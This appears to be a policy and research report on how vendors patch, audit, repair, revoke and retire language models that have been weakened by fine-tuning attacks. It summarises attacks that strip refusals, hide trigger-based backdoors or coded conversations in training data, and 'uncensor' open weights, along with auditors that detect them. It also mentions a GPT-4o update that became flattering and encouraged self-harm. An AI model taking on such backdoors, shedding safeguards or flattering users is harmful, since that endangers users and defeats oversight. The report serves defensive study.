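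Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given later, for example through a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A second limit is more relevant to most of the attacks in this field. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works for whole areas of science and engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. An attacker who wants threats or fraudulent emails needs a willing model with ordinary writing skills, and no developer can filter out those skills. Filtering doesn't always work for science and engineering either. Researchers found that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective.

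### Why earlier fine-tuned models stay broken

Even a perfect new base model leaves customers' existing fine-tuned models as weak as before, and the arithmetic of adapters shows why.

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. The layer's adapter consists of two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The tuned layer uses W + BA. Training keeps W fixed and chooses B and A so that W + BA works well on the customer's examples, which makes BA a correction to that particular W.

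When the developer replaces the base weights W with W′, it can leave the customer's model on the old weights. That model is still W + BA, so it gains nothing from the retraining. The developer can instead put the old adapter BA on the new weights, which gives W′ + BA. The developer tested W′ and the customer tested W + BA, but nobody has trained or tested W′ + BA.

A layer with a single weight shows how an old adapter can fail on a retrained base model. Suppose the weight W is 2 and the customer's examples require 3, so the adapter learns a correction of BA = 1. The developer then retrains the base model, and the new weight W′ is 2.6. With the old adapter the layer uses 3.6, which is wrong for the customer even though nothing is wrong with W′. The right correction is now 0.4, and finding it requires training on the customer's examples again. In a real model the mismatch is harder to predict,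 because changing one layer also changes the input to every later layer.

If the old adapter weakened the original model's refusals, it may also weaken those of the retrained model W′, or it may have little effect. If the layers of W′ are a different size, the adapter won't fit. Customers who tuned all the weights instead of using an adapter have the same problem, because their changes also started from the original weights W.

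Each customer has to tune the new base model on their own data and evaluate the result, unless somebody repairs the old tuned model directly. The evaluation has to cover safety as well as performance, since tuning on ordinary data can weaken the new model's safeguards too. This takes time, which is one reason vendors give notice before they withdraw a snapshot. An attacker can also tune the new model, so moving everyone to it helps only to the extent that the new model resists attack better than the old one.

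### Replacing closed and open models

The vendor of a closed model can move its traffic to a retrained model because every request passes through its own or its partners' machines. Casper and colleagues give an example from April 2025, when outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. A vendor can switch to a new version in the same way, at least for customers who haven't requested a particular snapshot or tuned their own model.

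A closed vendor can also offer different models to different people. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers could give the public a filtered model and keep a fully capable one for trusted users. This would suit subjects such as virology, where the same knowledge is useful to both researchers and attackers. It would also limit the damage from a fine-tuning attack on the public model, which would have less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover.

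The developer of an open-weight model can publish a retrained version but cannot withdraw the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back. Honest users may switch to a better version if they hear about it and have time to tune again, but an attacker will keep the weaker one. Developers of open-weight models therefore need to retrain before release, and to know by then how the model behaves once someone has removed its safeguards. Murphy and colleagues recommend that companies test every tunable model on the assumption that its safeguards will fail completely. As far as Casper and colleagues knew in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

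## Withdrawing customers' fine-tuned models

Patching the tuning service or retraining the base model doesn't change the fine-tuned models that customers already have. If one of those models is dangerous, the vendor has to use revocation, which means disabling the model or the customer's access. Revocation doesn't work on a tuned model that the customer has already downloaded.

Vendors can easily confuse revocation with three other actions. Blocking a new tuning job stops a model from being created but doesn't affect the customer's earlier ones. For example, OpenAI stopped accepting new tuning jobs on the old base models `babbage-002` and `davinci-002` in October 2024, but the models customers had already tuned from them kept working. Suspending an account cuts off the customer's access, including to tuned models that have nothing wrong with them. Shutting down a base model version withdraws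 it from all customers, along with the models tuned from it.

The difference between blocking tuning jobs and revoking tuned models will soon matter more at OpenAI, because the last customers who can still start tuning jobs there will lose that option on 6 January 2027. After that, there will be no new jobs to check, and the remaining risk from the service will come from the tuned models that already exist.

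### Published grounds and appeals

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services for purposes such as weapons development, threats and illicit goods. OpenAI explains the consequences on a help page about account warnings. Grounds for a warning include harmful content and attempts to bypass safeguards, which would presumably cover a fine-tuning attack, although the help page doesn't mention tuning. There are three levels of action:

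- A warning gives the customer a chance to correct the problem, sometimes by a deadline.
- A temporary suspension limits access for a period.
- A closure is permanent. It can follow repeated violations, and for some violations OpenAI may send a warning first.

Customers can appeal against all three through a link in the email they receive. To appeal against a warning or closure, they explain why they think OpenAI made a mistake and give details of their account activity. OpenAI does not guarantee that it will restore the account, even if an appeal appears successful.

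If a customer gives each end user of its product an identifier, OpenAI may also respond to one user's suspicious cybersecurity activity by temporarily revoking only that user's access to certain models. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI says in its rules for GPT-5 that it currently cannot unblock an identifier.

These procedures are for accounts, organisations and end users, and OpenAI doesn't describe one for disabling a single tuned model. Closing an account is a much less targeted measure. In the forum thread *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer whose app has thousands of public users worries that a warning could lead to losing every model they have tuned. The developer suspects that users' requests caused the warning, so the models may not have been the cause. The post is unverified, and OpenAI's help page doesn't explain what happens to tuned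 models when an account closes.

Customers may also have less recourse when the dispute is about tuning. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, another developer complains of finding no way to challenge OpenAI's rejection of a training file. Microsoft at least names the categories of harm it found and tells the customer to fix the data and try again, but that advice is of little use to someone whose finished model has stopped working. A vendor that revokes a model should therefore give the customer a reason, a deadline where the danger allows one, and an appeal, as it already does for accounts.

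### Finding models tuned before the fix

A vendor can look for affected models by rescreening old training files, retesting the tuned models, or reviewing how customers have used them. Which of these it can do depends on which files, models and usage records it has kept.

To screen training data again, a provider needs the training file and a record of which model came from it. OpenAI's platform creates such a record. In OpenAI's example for developers, the job record links the tuned model to its base snapshot, the customer's organisation, the training file and the settings. The example file has no expiry date, but this doesn't show how long OpenAI keeps files.

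Screening these files again with simple moderation would miss most of the subtler attacks. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the training data for the eight attacks in their auditing study, and it flagged nothing for most of them. In one case, they hid 10 attack examples among 990 harmless ones. The tool flagged some of the harmless examples, including a passage about death, but none of the 10 attack examples.

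Retesting a fine-tuned model requires the model itself and, to see what the tuning changed, the snapshot it came from. A closed vendor has both until it deletes them, so it can retest a model even after the training file is gone, but the file is the best guide to the questions that would expose a hidden attack. Retesting also produces new mistakes, as the developer in the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* found. A vendor that retested every model on its platform would probably see many such failures among honest customers' models.

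Reviewing how a model was used requires stored requests and answers. OpenAI says one of its main interfaces stores answers for 30 days by default. It may keep other records for enforcement, but if 30 days were all it had, nobody could review the first five months of use when an attack was discovered after six. OpenAI would have even less to review for customers whose agreements forbid it to retain their data. A review also finds nothing if the attacker hasn't used the model yet, and it may miss coded conversations, some of which look like ordinary verse. But it can show whether somebody obtained harmful help, which matters when the vendor decides what to do about the account.

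Keeping training files longer would make all of this easier, but many businesses tune models on confidential data and would reasonably object to a vendor keeping it indefinitely. A fair compromise would be to keep the files for as long as the tuned model stays in service, since the model preserves some of what was in them.

### What auditing agents caught

Egler and colleagues ran the most thorough published test of how to search for malicious fine-tuned models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of tools and general instructions that didn't name any attack, then had it audit each of eight attack models and five harmless ones 20 times. The table gives the share of attacks it caught at false alarm rates of 0%, 1% and 5%.

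| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| File and questions, with ten audits reviewed by a final auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

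The auditor with all the tools did best at a 1% false-alarm rate but caught almost nothing when no false alarms were allowed. The extra tools helped it find attacks but also led it to give some harmless models high scores. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong auditor can get even a sound model to misbehave, and may then blame the customer's training. The adapted safety test or the ten-audit version looks like the better choice for a decision with serious consequences. However, the first two columns differ by only one false alarm in 100 audits, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

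Some attacks were much harder to find than others. The auditor had the most trouble with a model whose training data consisted only of number sequences, written by another model that had learned to misbehave. The auditor noticed the 10 examples hidden among 990 only when another model summarised the whole file for it. But it often worked out the backdoored model's secret trigger and explained what it did.

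A vendor searching old models has two advantages that this study didn't test. It already knows the attack, so it can tell the auditor what to look for. And attackers who tuned their models before anyone used such auditors had little reason to plant text that would mislead one. Egler and colleagues expect future attackers to try this, although their own attempts to distract the auditor failed. A newer auditor may also do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which is well behind today's best models.

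### Applying the results to 50,000 models

Suppose a vendor has 50,000 tuned models on its platform, of which 50 are malicious. It audits all of them once with the full set of tools, and the study's rates hold:

- Malicious models caught: 0.562 × 50 ≈ 28
- Malicious models missed: 50 − 28 = 22
- Honest customers flagged: 0.01 × 49,950 ≈ 500

The vendor gets about 528 flags, of which only 28 (5.3%) are correct. If it deleted every flagged model, about 500 honest customers would lose their work and 22 malicious models would still be running. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 999 honest customers for every attacker, even though the auditor wrongly flags only one honest customer in 100.

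The estimate of 500 is also very uncertain, because it comes from that single false alarm in 100 audits. A standard 95% confidence interval for one false alarm in 100 audits is about 0.03% to 5.4%, which would mean 13 to 2,700 honest customers. Even this range is too narrow, since the 100 audits covered only five harmless jobs. For the same reason, a vendor shouldn't conclude that the ten-audit version would flag nobody on a platform with tens of thousands of different datasets.

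The vendor can improve these odds by narrowing the search before the audit, since an attack may work only on certain snapshots or need a certain kind of training data. If this reduced the search to 1,000 models that included all 50 malicious ones, the same auditor would still catch 28 but would flag only about 10 honest customers, so roughly three in four flags would be correct.

Running the audit again on the 528 flagged models would help less than it seems, because the auditor would probably repeat some of its errors. It gave high scores to a harmless model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information, and it would probably make the same mistake again. A person could settle that case quickly by asking the customer what the data was for. Even if the errors were independent, a second audit would clear 12 of the 28 malicious models along with all but five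 of the honest customers.

One person could review all 528 flags by hand in about six months, at two hours each. A simple audit, using only the file and questions, cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the tuning job. Auditing all 50,000 models this way would cost about $50,000. More accurate versions cost more, at least $500,000 for the one that uses ten audits.

A review can find that the customer carried out an attack, that ordinary training weakened the safeguards by accident, or that nothing is wrong. Only the first finding justifies permanent revocation and action against the account. During the review, the vendor can filter the model's answers more strictly or, if the danger seems serious, suspend the model. It can undo either step if the customer is innocent. Deleting the model is worse, even when the suspicion is correct, because it destroys evidence the vendor may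 need for an appeal or for finding similar models.

### Repairing a model instead of revoking it

For customers who weakened their models by accident, the vendor could restore the safeguards and let them keep the rest of their tuning. The original base model is the natural reference, because it shows how the tuned model would have responded to harmful requests without the customer's training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, propose a repair of this kind that needs no further training:

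1. Give the base model harmful and harmless prompts, and record its internal state (a long list of numbers) at the end of each prompt.
2. Subtract the average state for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v, which roughly represents how the model's state changes when it meets a harmful request. In the main version, each layer has its own v.
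3. In each layer, replace certain tables of weights W with W + λv(vᵀW). This makes the part of the output that lies along v stronger by a factor of 1 + λ and leaves the rest of it unchanged. For the smaller models λ was 0.2, an increase of 20%.
4. Store the change as an adapter, and add it to any model tuned from the same base.

The first two steps do not use the tuned model, so one adapter works for every customer who started from the same base model. Finding the direction for a small model took one or two minutes on a single GPU. This approach would suit a vendor with thousands of tuned models much better than one that has to locate the damage in each model.

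Han and Takahashi tried the adapter on public models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also tested two earlier repairs on the smallest models. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. RESTA takes the difference between the safe base model and a copy without its safeguards, and adds part of that difference to the tuned weights. The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

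| | Resists harmful requests | Resists cyber misuse | Accepts harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Eight tuned models, average | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

The adapter more than restored the 4.9 points of resistance to harmful requests lost in tuning, and its side effects were much smaller than SafetyLock's. But a score of 59.3 means that harmful requests still succeeded about 41% of the time, averaged over the tests. The base model was itself weak, and this kind of repair only brings a tuned model back to about the level of its base. If the vendor has just learned that the base model's safeguards are inadequate, repair won't be enough.

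The results for larger models were mixed. On four models fine-tuned from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, resistance to harmful requests rose from 52.7 to 58.3. However, acceptance of harmless requests fell from 41.1 to 33.5, and knowledge and reasoning fell from 43.0 to 40.5, so customers would probably notice the repair. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, resistance to harmful requests rose by only 1.3 points. Three of the eight small Llama models in the table also got worse overall.

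Some of these side effects may be avoidable. When Han and Takahashi used ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts in step 1, two models that had started refusing more harmless requests refused fewer of them.

The measurements are also noisy. Three language models voted on whether each answer was harmful or correct, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. On the small models, relying on one particular judge instead of the vote could turn the measured gain in safety into a loss. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the size of each change as approximate. For high-stakes uses, they recommend testing a model with and without the adapter before release.

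The study excludes the threats that matter most after a deliberate attack. Han and Takahashi used fixed test prompts, so no attacker adapted prompts to the repaired model, and they assumed that attackers can't access the weights. They didn't design the adapter for models with a hidden trigger or test it on models trained to converse in code. Egler and colleagues' auditor looked for both kinds. Among the larger models, those that somebody had deliberately "uncensored" tended to gain less from the adapter. Han and Takahashi also warn that a leaked adapter could help somebody weaken a model's refusals, and they plan to control its release.

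Some of these limits matter less to a closed vendor, because it holds the weights and the customer can't remove the adapter. But the study covered only open-weight models. A vendor could reasonably offer honest customers a choice between repair and tuning again on a newer base model, and revoke attackers' models. It should ask before repairing, since the repaired model will behave differently from the one the customer tested and approved.

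### What outsiders cannot check

Where researchers have published the dates of their disclosures to vendors, no vendor announced that it had revoked models tuned before the discovery. Google's confirmed fix covered only new jobs, and OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned no fix when they let Kazdan and colleagues publish. The eight attack models in Egler and colleagues' study kept running on OpenAI's platform long enough for hundreds of audits, many of which included openly harmful requests. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't look for such models, because it may have known about the research.

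Vendors may revoke models without announcing it. On a closed platform, only the vendor and the customer can see a fine-tuned model, and an attacker who loses one is unlikely to complain publicly. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a vendor searched its past fine-tuning jobs after an attack, how many models it disabled, how many of those belonged to honest customers, or how many appeals succeeded. A vendor could publish this information without helping attackers.

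Researchers who report an attack could check part of this themselves, since they usually still have the models they made while testing it. With the vendor's agreement, they could leave those models in place, send each one the same request every week, and publish the date it stopped working alongside the date of the fix.

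## Shutting down model versions on closed platforms

A vendor that cannot find every damaged model can still remove them all by shutting down the snapshot they were fine-tuned from. This also removes the models of customers who did nothing wrong, so vendors usually give months of notice.

### The life of a hosted version

OpenAI classifies each of its models as active, deprecated or shut down. Active models are available to customers, and OpenAI has not announced their retirement. Deprecated models have a retirement date but keep working until then. Shut-down models no longer accept requests through the standard API. Deprecation alone therefore doesn't reduce exposure, because attackers' fine-tuned models keep running.

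Customers can request a model by an undated name, such as `gpt-4o`, or by a dated one, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. According to older OpenAI documentation, the undated name typically points to the latest dated version, or snapshot, and customers typically get an email two weeks before this changes. Many customers avoid unexpected changes by using a dated name, which "pins" them to one snapshot. A fine-tuned model is effectively always pinned, because its weights or adapter come from one snapshot.

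Pinning limits how quickly a vendor can move customers off a vulnerable model. If OpenAI points the undated model name to a repaired snapshot, customers who pinned the old one stay on it until OpenAI shuts it down, and all models fine-tuned from it keep running on it until then.

OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

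### OpenAI's notice periods

OpenAI promises these minimum periods between announcing a retirement and carrying it out:

- Generally available models: six months.
- Specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding, and image-generation models: three months.
- Preview models: much less, for example two weeks.

OpenAI can retire a model sooner if "safety or compliance concerns" require it. In the June 2026 version of the policy, OpenAI added that it would give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases. The policy doesn't define a safety concern or set a minimum notice period for one. A cheap and reliable fine-tuning attack could reasonably count, but none of the shutdown announcements in that version mentions such an attack. Where OpenAI gave reasons, they were declining usage, reliability and making it easier for developers to choose a model.

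OpenAI does not always give the notice it promises. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both would shut down on 14 January 2027. Under OpenAI's own categories, these appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice, but customers got three. A user complained in the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown comes "without required notice". OpenAI gives no reason alongside the dates and doesn't say that it used the safety exception, so the short notice is not evidence that an attack prompted the decision.

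### From outliving the base model to following it

In August 2023, OpenAI announced that it would replace its original fine-tuning interface and that models tuned through the old one would stop working on 4 January 2024. Customers who wanted to keep a tuned model had to train it again on a newer base model.

OpenAI was more generous with `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, a snapshot from June 2023. It shut down the base model on 13 September 2024 but let customers keep using the models they had already tuned from it, and only stopped them from tuning new ones. This was convenient for honest customers, but it also left every damaged model derived from the snapshot in service.

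In November 2026, OpenAI's rule was that fine-tuned versions follow the same shutdown schedule as their base models. However, OpenAI had scheduled the base models `babbage-002` and `davinci-002` for shutdown on 28 September 2026 and their fine-tuned versions for 23 October, 25 days later.

### Three years of exposure for GPT-3.5

Qi and colleagues published their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo in October 2023. The models they attacked almost certainly came from the June snapshot, because OpenAI didn't announce the next one until November. The table shows how long a model tuned with their method could have stayed in service if OpenAI didn't revoke it.

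| Date | Event | Months after publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Qi and colleagues publish the attack | 0 |
| 13 September 2024 | OpenAI shuts down the June 2023 base snapshot, but tuned models keep running | 11 |
| 22 April 2026 | OpenAI announces a shutdown date for tuned GPT-3.5 models | 30 |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of tuned GPT-3.5 models | 36 |

The exposure therefore lasted about three years from publication. It lasted 1,158 days, or about 38 months, from 22 August 2023, when OpenAI announced fine-tuning through the new interface.

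Of this 36-month delay, 30 months passed before OpenAI announced a shutdown date, and the last six were customers' notice period. If OpenAI had shut down the tuned models along with their base model, as it does now, the exposure would have lasted about 11 months. If it had announced the shutdown when the attack became public and given the usual six months' notice, the exposure would have lasted six months.

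Several sources indicate that the October shutdown went ahead. Four days later, Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reported that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1. endoflife.date, a tracker that volunteers can edit, lists 23 October as the end date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) gives the same date for o3-mini and o4-mini. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes any of the October models.

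These accounts are about base models, so the evidence for tuned GPT-3.5 models is less direct. However, OpenAI had scheduled the tuned models to be shut down on the same day, and it seems unlikely that it left them running when it shut down the rest.

### The end of self-serve tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI is closing its tuning service in steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used the service could not start.
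- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not create new jobs.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to create new jobs either.

OpenAI says that existing fine-tuned models will keep running until it deprecates their base models. It must mean until it shuts the base models down, because a deprecated model, by OpenAI's definition, still works.

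This promise does little for many customers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to shut down eight days after the service closes to its last customers, and their tuned versions will shut down with them. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a user lists GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and a GPT-4o snapshot among the models still open to tuning, and all three have the same shutdown date. A customer who tunes one of them on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result.

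The January shutdown will also remove attack models that no patch could affect. Kazdan and colleagues first reported their attack on GPT-4o to OpenAI on 17 January 2025, so a GPT-4o model fine-tuned with it then could have run for almost exactly two years. The shutdown will also remove any models that Egler and colleagues built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for their auditing study, if OpenAI still has them.

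Honest customers who lose a tuned model have no equivalent to move to. In April 2026 a customer with a tuned version of GPT-4.1 nano, then due to shut down in October, asked on OpenAI's forum about the replacement OpenAI recommended. The answer, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), was that the recommended model was not available for tuning, and that anyone who needed a tuned replacement should use a model OpenAI still supported for tuning. A customer who then chose GPT-4.1 mini will lose the second model less than three months after the first.

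In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with models tuned from GPT-4.1 mini asks whether the money spent on them was wasted. Another user replies that GPT-4.1 customers can probably expect six months' notice before shutdown, but those customers got three months.

OpenAI's notice about the tuning service gives no reason for closing it. One person in the thread guesses that the company wants the computing power for other things. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) gives this guess some support. It quotes OpenAI as saying that it generally retires models two generations back because this "frees up compute", but the statement is about chat models in ChatGPT, the company's consumer product, and doesn't mention tuning.

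There is no public evidence that attacks led OpenAI to close its fine-tuning service. Turning away new customers first would hinder attackers with new accounts, but it is also an ordinary way to wind down a product. Letting established customers continue for eight months doesn't suggest an emergency. Another company, Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, ended its fine-tuning service in September 2025. Whatever the reason, closing the service stops new attacks through it more completely than any of the patches researchers have tested.

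### How long tuned models last elsewhere

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, retires fine-tuned models on a different schedule from their base models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, gives 31 March 2027 as the date when tuned GPT-4o models stop working. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* from Change Radar, a service that tracks changes to vendors' documentation, Microsoft planned to retire standard deployments of the base model on 31 March 2026 and other types on 1 October. A tuned GPT-4o model on Microsoft's platform can therefore keep working for six months to a year after its base model is retired.

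For GPT-4.1, Microsoft will stop accepting tuning jobs when it retires the base model, and will keep existing tuned models running for one more year. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-3.5, but without an end date. The extra year lets honest customers rebuild their models and test the replacements, but it also lets an attacker who hasn't been caught keep using a tuned model.

Microsoft also used its longer support to attract OpenAI's customers. In February 2026 it invited them to bring their training data and existing code, and gave new customers until 31 March to start tuning GPT-4o. When one platform retires a model, customers can therefore move to another that still offers it. An attacker could do the same with a harmful training file, although Microsoft has its own checks on the data and the finished model.

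Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Kazdan and colleagues attacked Claude 3 Haiku, has its own rules. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models that Amazon's cloud division launched there before 7 September 2026. Each stays on the platform for at least a year before its end-of-life date, including at least six months in a "Legacy" state. During the Legacy period:

- Customers cannot start new tuning jobs, but can keep using models they have already tuned and put them into service in new on-demand deployments.
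- New customers cannot adopt the model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it.
- After at least three months, the model's developer can raise the price for the customers who remain.

After the end-of-life date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the Legacy period at six months or 45 days, depending on the model. The only safety exception AWS mentions is for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms.

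The 15-day rule is a useful precaution, even if AWS didn't intend it as one. It can disable a damaged model that its owner has forgotten, without affecting owners who still use theirs. An attacker who knows the rule can get around it by sending a request every two weeks.

Claude 3 Haiku reached its end of life on 10 September 2026 in the United States, most of Europe and some other regions, about 20 months after Kazdan and colleagues first reported their attack to OpenAI. The date was 13 November in the remaining regions, except Canada, where it was 27 November. AWS lists the model as entering the Legacy state in these later regions only in October, which left customers 31 to 43 days instead of the promised six months.

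Google retires some models by automatically redirecting requests for the old version to a newer one. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), requests to the Gemini API for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash go to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December 2026. Customers' software keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost change.

A redirect moves customers off a weak base model on a known date, even if they do nothing. Tuned models can't be redirected in the same way, because an adapter made for Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't fit its replacement. Google would have to keep the old base model running for those customers, send their requests to a model without their tuning, or have them tune again.

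Each platform sets its own shutdown dates, so a model can be gone from one and still running on another, even within a single company. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but left it in the API.

| Model | Earlier end | Later end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | OpenAI's API, 14 January 2027 | 11 months |
| Tuned GPT-4o | OpenAI, 14 January 2027 | Microsoft, 31 March 2027 | 11 weeks |
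| Claude 3 Haiku | Bedrock in the United States, 10 September 2026 | Bedrock in Canada, 27 November 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, 30 November 2026 (tentative) | Bedrock, 8 April 2027 | 18 weeks |

A researcher who reports an attack on a closed model should tell every company that serves it. Anyone measuring how long the model was exposed should count up to the date the last platform shuts it down. For tuned GPT-4o that date is 31 March 2027, over 26 months after Kazdan and colleagues' first report.

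### Fast and slow retirement

A quick shutdown is expensive for customers even when they have only used the base model. TecAdmin compares prices for GPT-5 mini, which is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, with those of GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends. Suppose a business sends 1 billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back:

- GPT-5 mini: 1,000 × $0.25 + 200 × $2.00 = $650
- GPT-6.1 Terra: 1,000 × $1.00 + 200 × $5.00 = $2,000

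The cheaper GPT-6 Luna would cost $200, less than the business pays now, but the business would have to check that it is good enough. Some software also needs changes, because the new models reject certain settings that GPT-5 accepted.

Customers with tuned models have to do all this and also retrain, if a suitable base model is available for tuning. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* calls customisation the "clearest casualty" of a retirement. Customers' objections can also delay a retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it because some subscribers said they needed more time.

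How much a quick shutdown helps depends on how easily attackers can repeat the attack. Qi and colleagues' attack cost less than $0.20, so an attacker who loses a tuned model can make another in an afternoon if the service and the new base model are just as weak. In that case, a shutdown hurts honest customers far more than attackers. Customers who weakened their models by accident will probably do the same to the new base. A vendor should therefore fix the tuning service, or at least have a more resistant base model ready, before it forces everyone to move.

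Once a fix exists, the vendor can immediately stop new tuning jobs on the weak snapshot, as AWS does during the Legacy period, and announce the shutdown at the same time. Honest customers still get their six months' notice. For GPT-3.5, this would have cut exposure by up to 30 months.

The main objection to early retirement is that researchers keep finding new attacks. If each one meant retiring a model within six months, customers could spend most of their time moving between snapshots, and they might start to distrust such platforms. Vendors could avoid this by retiring models early only for attacks that are cheap, restore seriously dangerous abilities and work much less well on the replacement. Many attacks would fail the last condition, because there is little evidence that newer models resist fine-tuning better.

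Giving less than six months' notice makes sense only when the danger is severe and the vendor can't identify the models responsible. A model that helps people make biological weapons would justify a shutdown within days, but one that writes insults would not. OpenAI's safety exception lets it make this distinction, but customers could plan better if the policy explained which dangers would trigger the exception and how much notice to expect.

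## Why released weights cannot be recalled

The vendor of a closed model can end everyone's access by shutting the model down, so it can choose how much notice to give. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because the copies people have already made keep working. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the weights to get past the refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access.

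The argument that nobody can recall released weights has four premises:

1. Copies of the weights sit on machines the developer does not control.
2. No channel pushes updates to those copies.
3. Installing an update is optional.
4. An attacker chooses which version to use.

If all four claims are true, a weakness found after release stays available to anyone who wants to exploit it, however good the repair is. The evidence for the claims is mostly strong, but it has exceptions, particularly to the claim about updates.

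### How quickly copies spread

According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models in May 2026 that users had altered to remove their refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. These users edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning them, but the result is much the same. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the maker of a free tool for removing refusals claims that people have used it to create more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and downloads overstate the number of people, since one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

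He also claims to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If so, Google had at most 90 minutes to discover a problem and withdraw the model before an altered copy existed. Deleting the original later wouldn't remove that copy, which has a different name and belongs to a different account.

A developer cannot roll back a model's release, but stopping downloads can slow its spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The effect is probably greatest for very large models, which few people can run at home. Most users of such a model depend on a host, which can stop serving it, but a determined attacker can download the weights and rent a machine to run them.

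### WizardLM-2

A research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, on 15 April 2024 and took it down within about a day. The team explained in a post on X that it had missed a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and some of them put copies back on Hugging Face. According to Together AI's list of retired models, the company kept hosting WizardLM-2 until 24 April 2025, more than a year after Microsoft withdrew it.

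Microsoft acted faster than most developers could and has more lawyers than most, but the team had published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably grants permission to use, change and share them. People who kept their copies were within their rights, and so was a host that charged customers to use one.

Hosts had little reason to follow Microsoft's example, because the team had skipped a test, not found that the models were dangerous. Their response therefore doesn't show that hosts would ignore an urgent warning. If Microsoft had announced that the models could help someone make a weapon, Together AI would probably have dropped them much sooner. The copies on private machines would have remained either way.

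### Updates that nobody delivers

Zingg and colleagues compare a weakness in a model with a security hole in ordinary software. Ordinary software has established ways to deliver a fix, such as app stores, package managers (tools that install and update software components) and automatic updaters, but no such system exists for models in use. People can run an open-weight model offline and never hear that a better version exists. Many have also fine-tuned their copy, so the update may not fit it, or may break the product they built on it.

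Replacing a model's file on Hugging Face can still change the weights that some users run. Many programs load a model from there by name and, unless the programmer has specified a version, get whatever weights are there at the time. The replacement can therefore reach new installations, and some existing ones the next time they check for changes, but not a saved copy on a machine that never checks.

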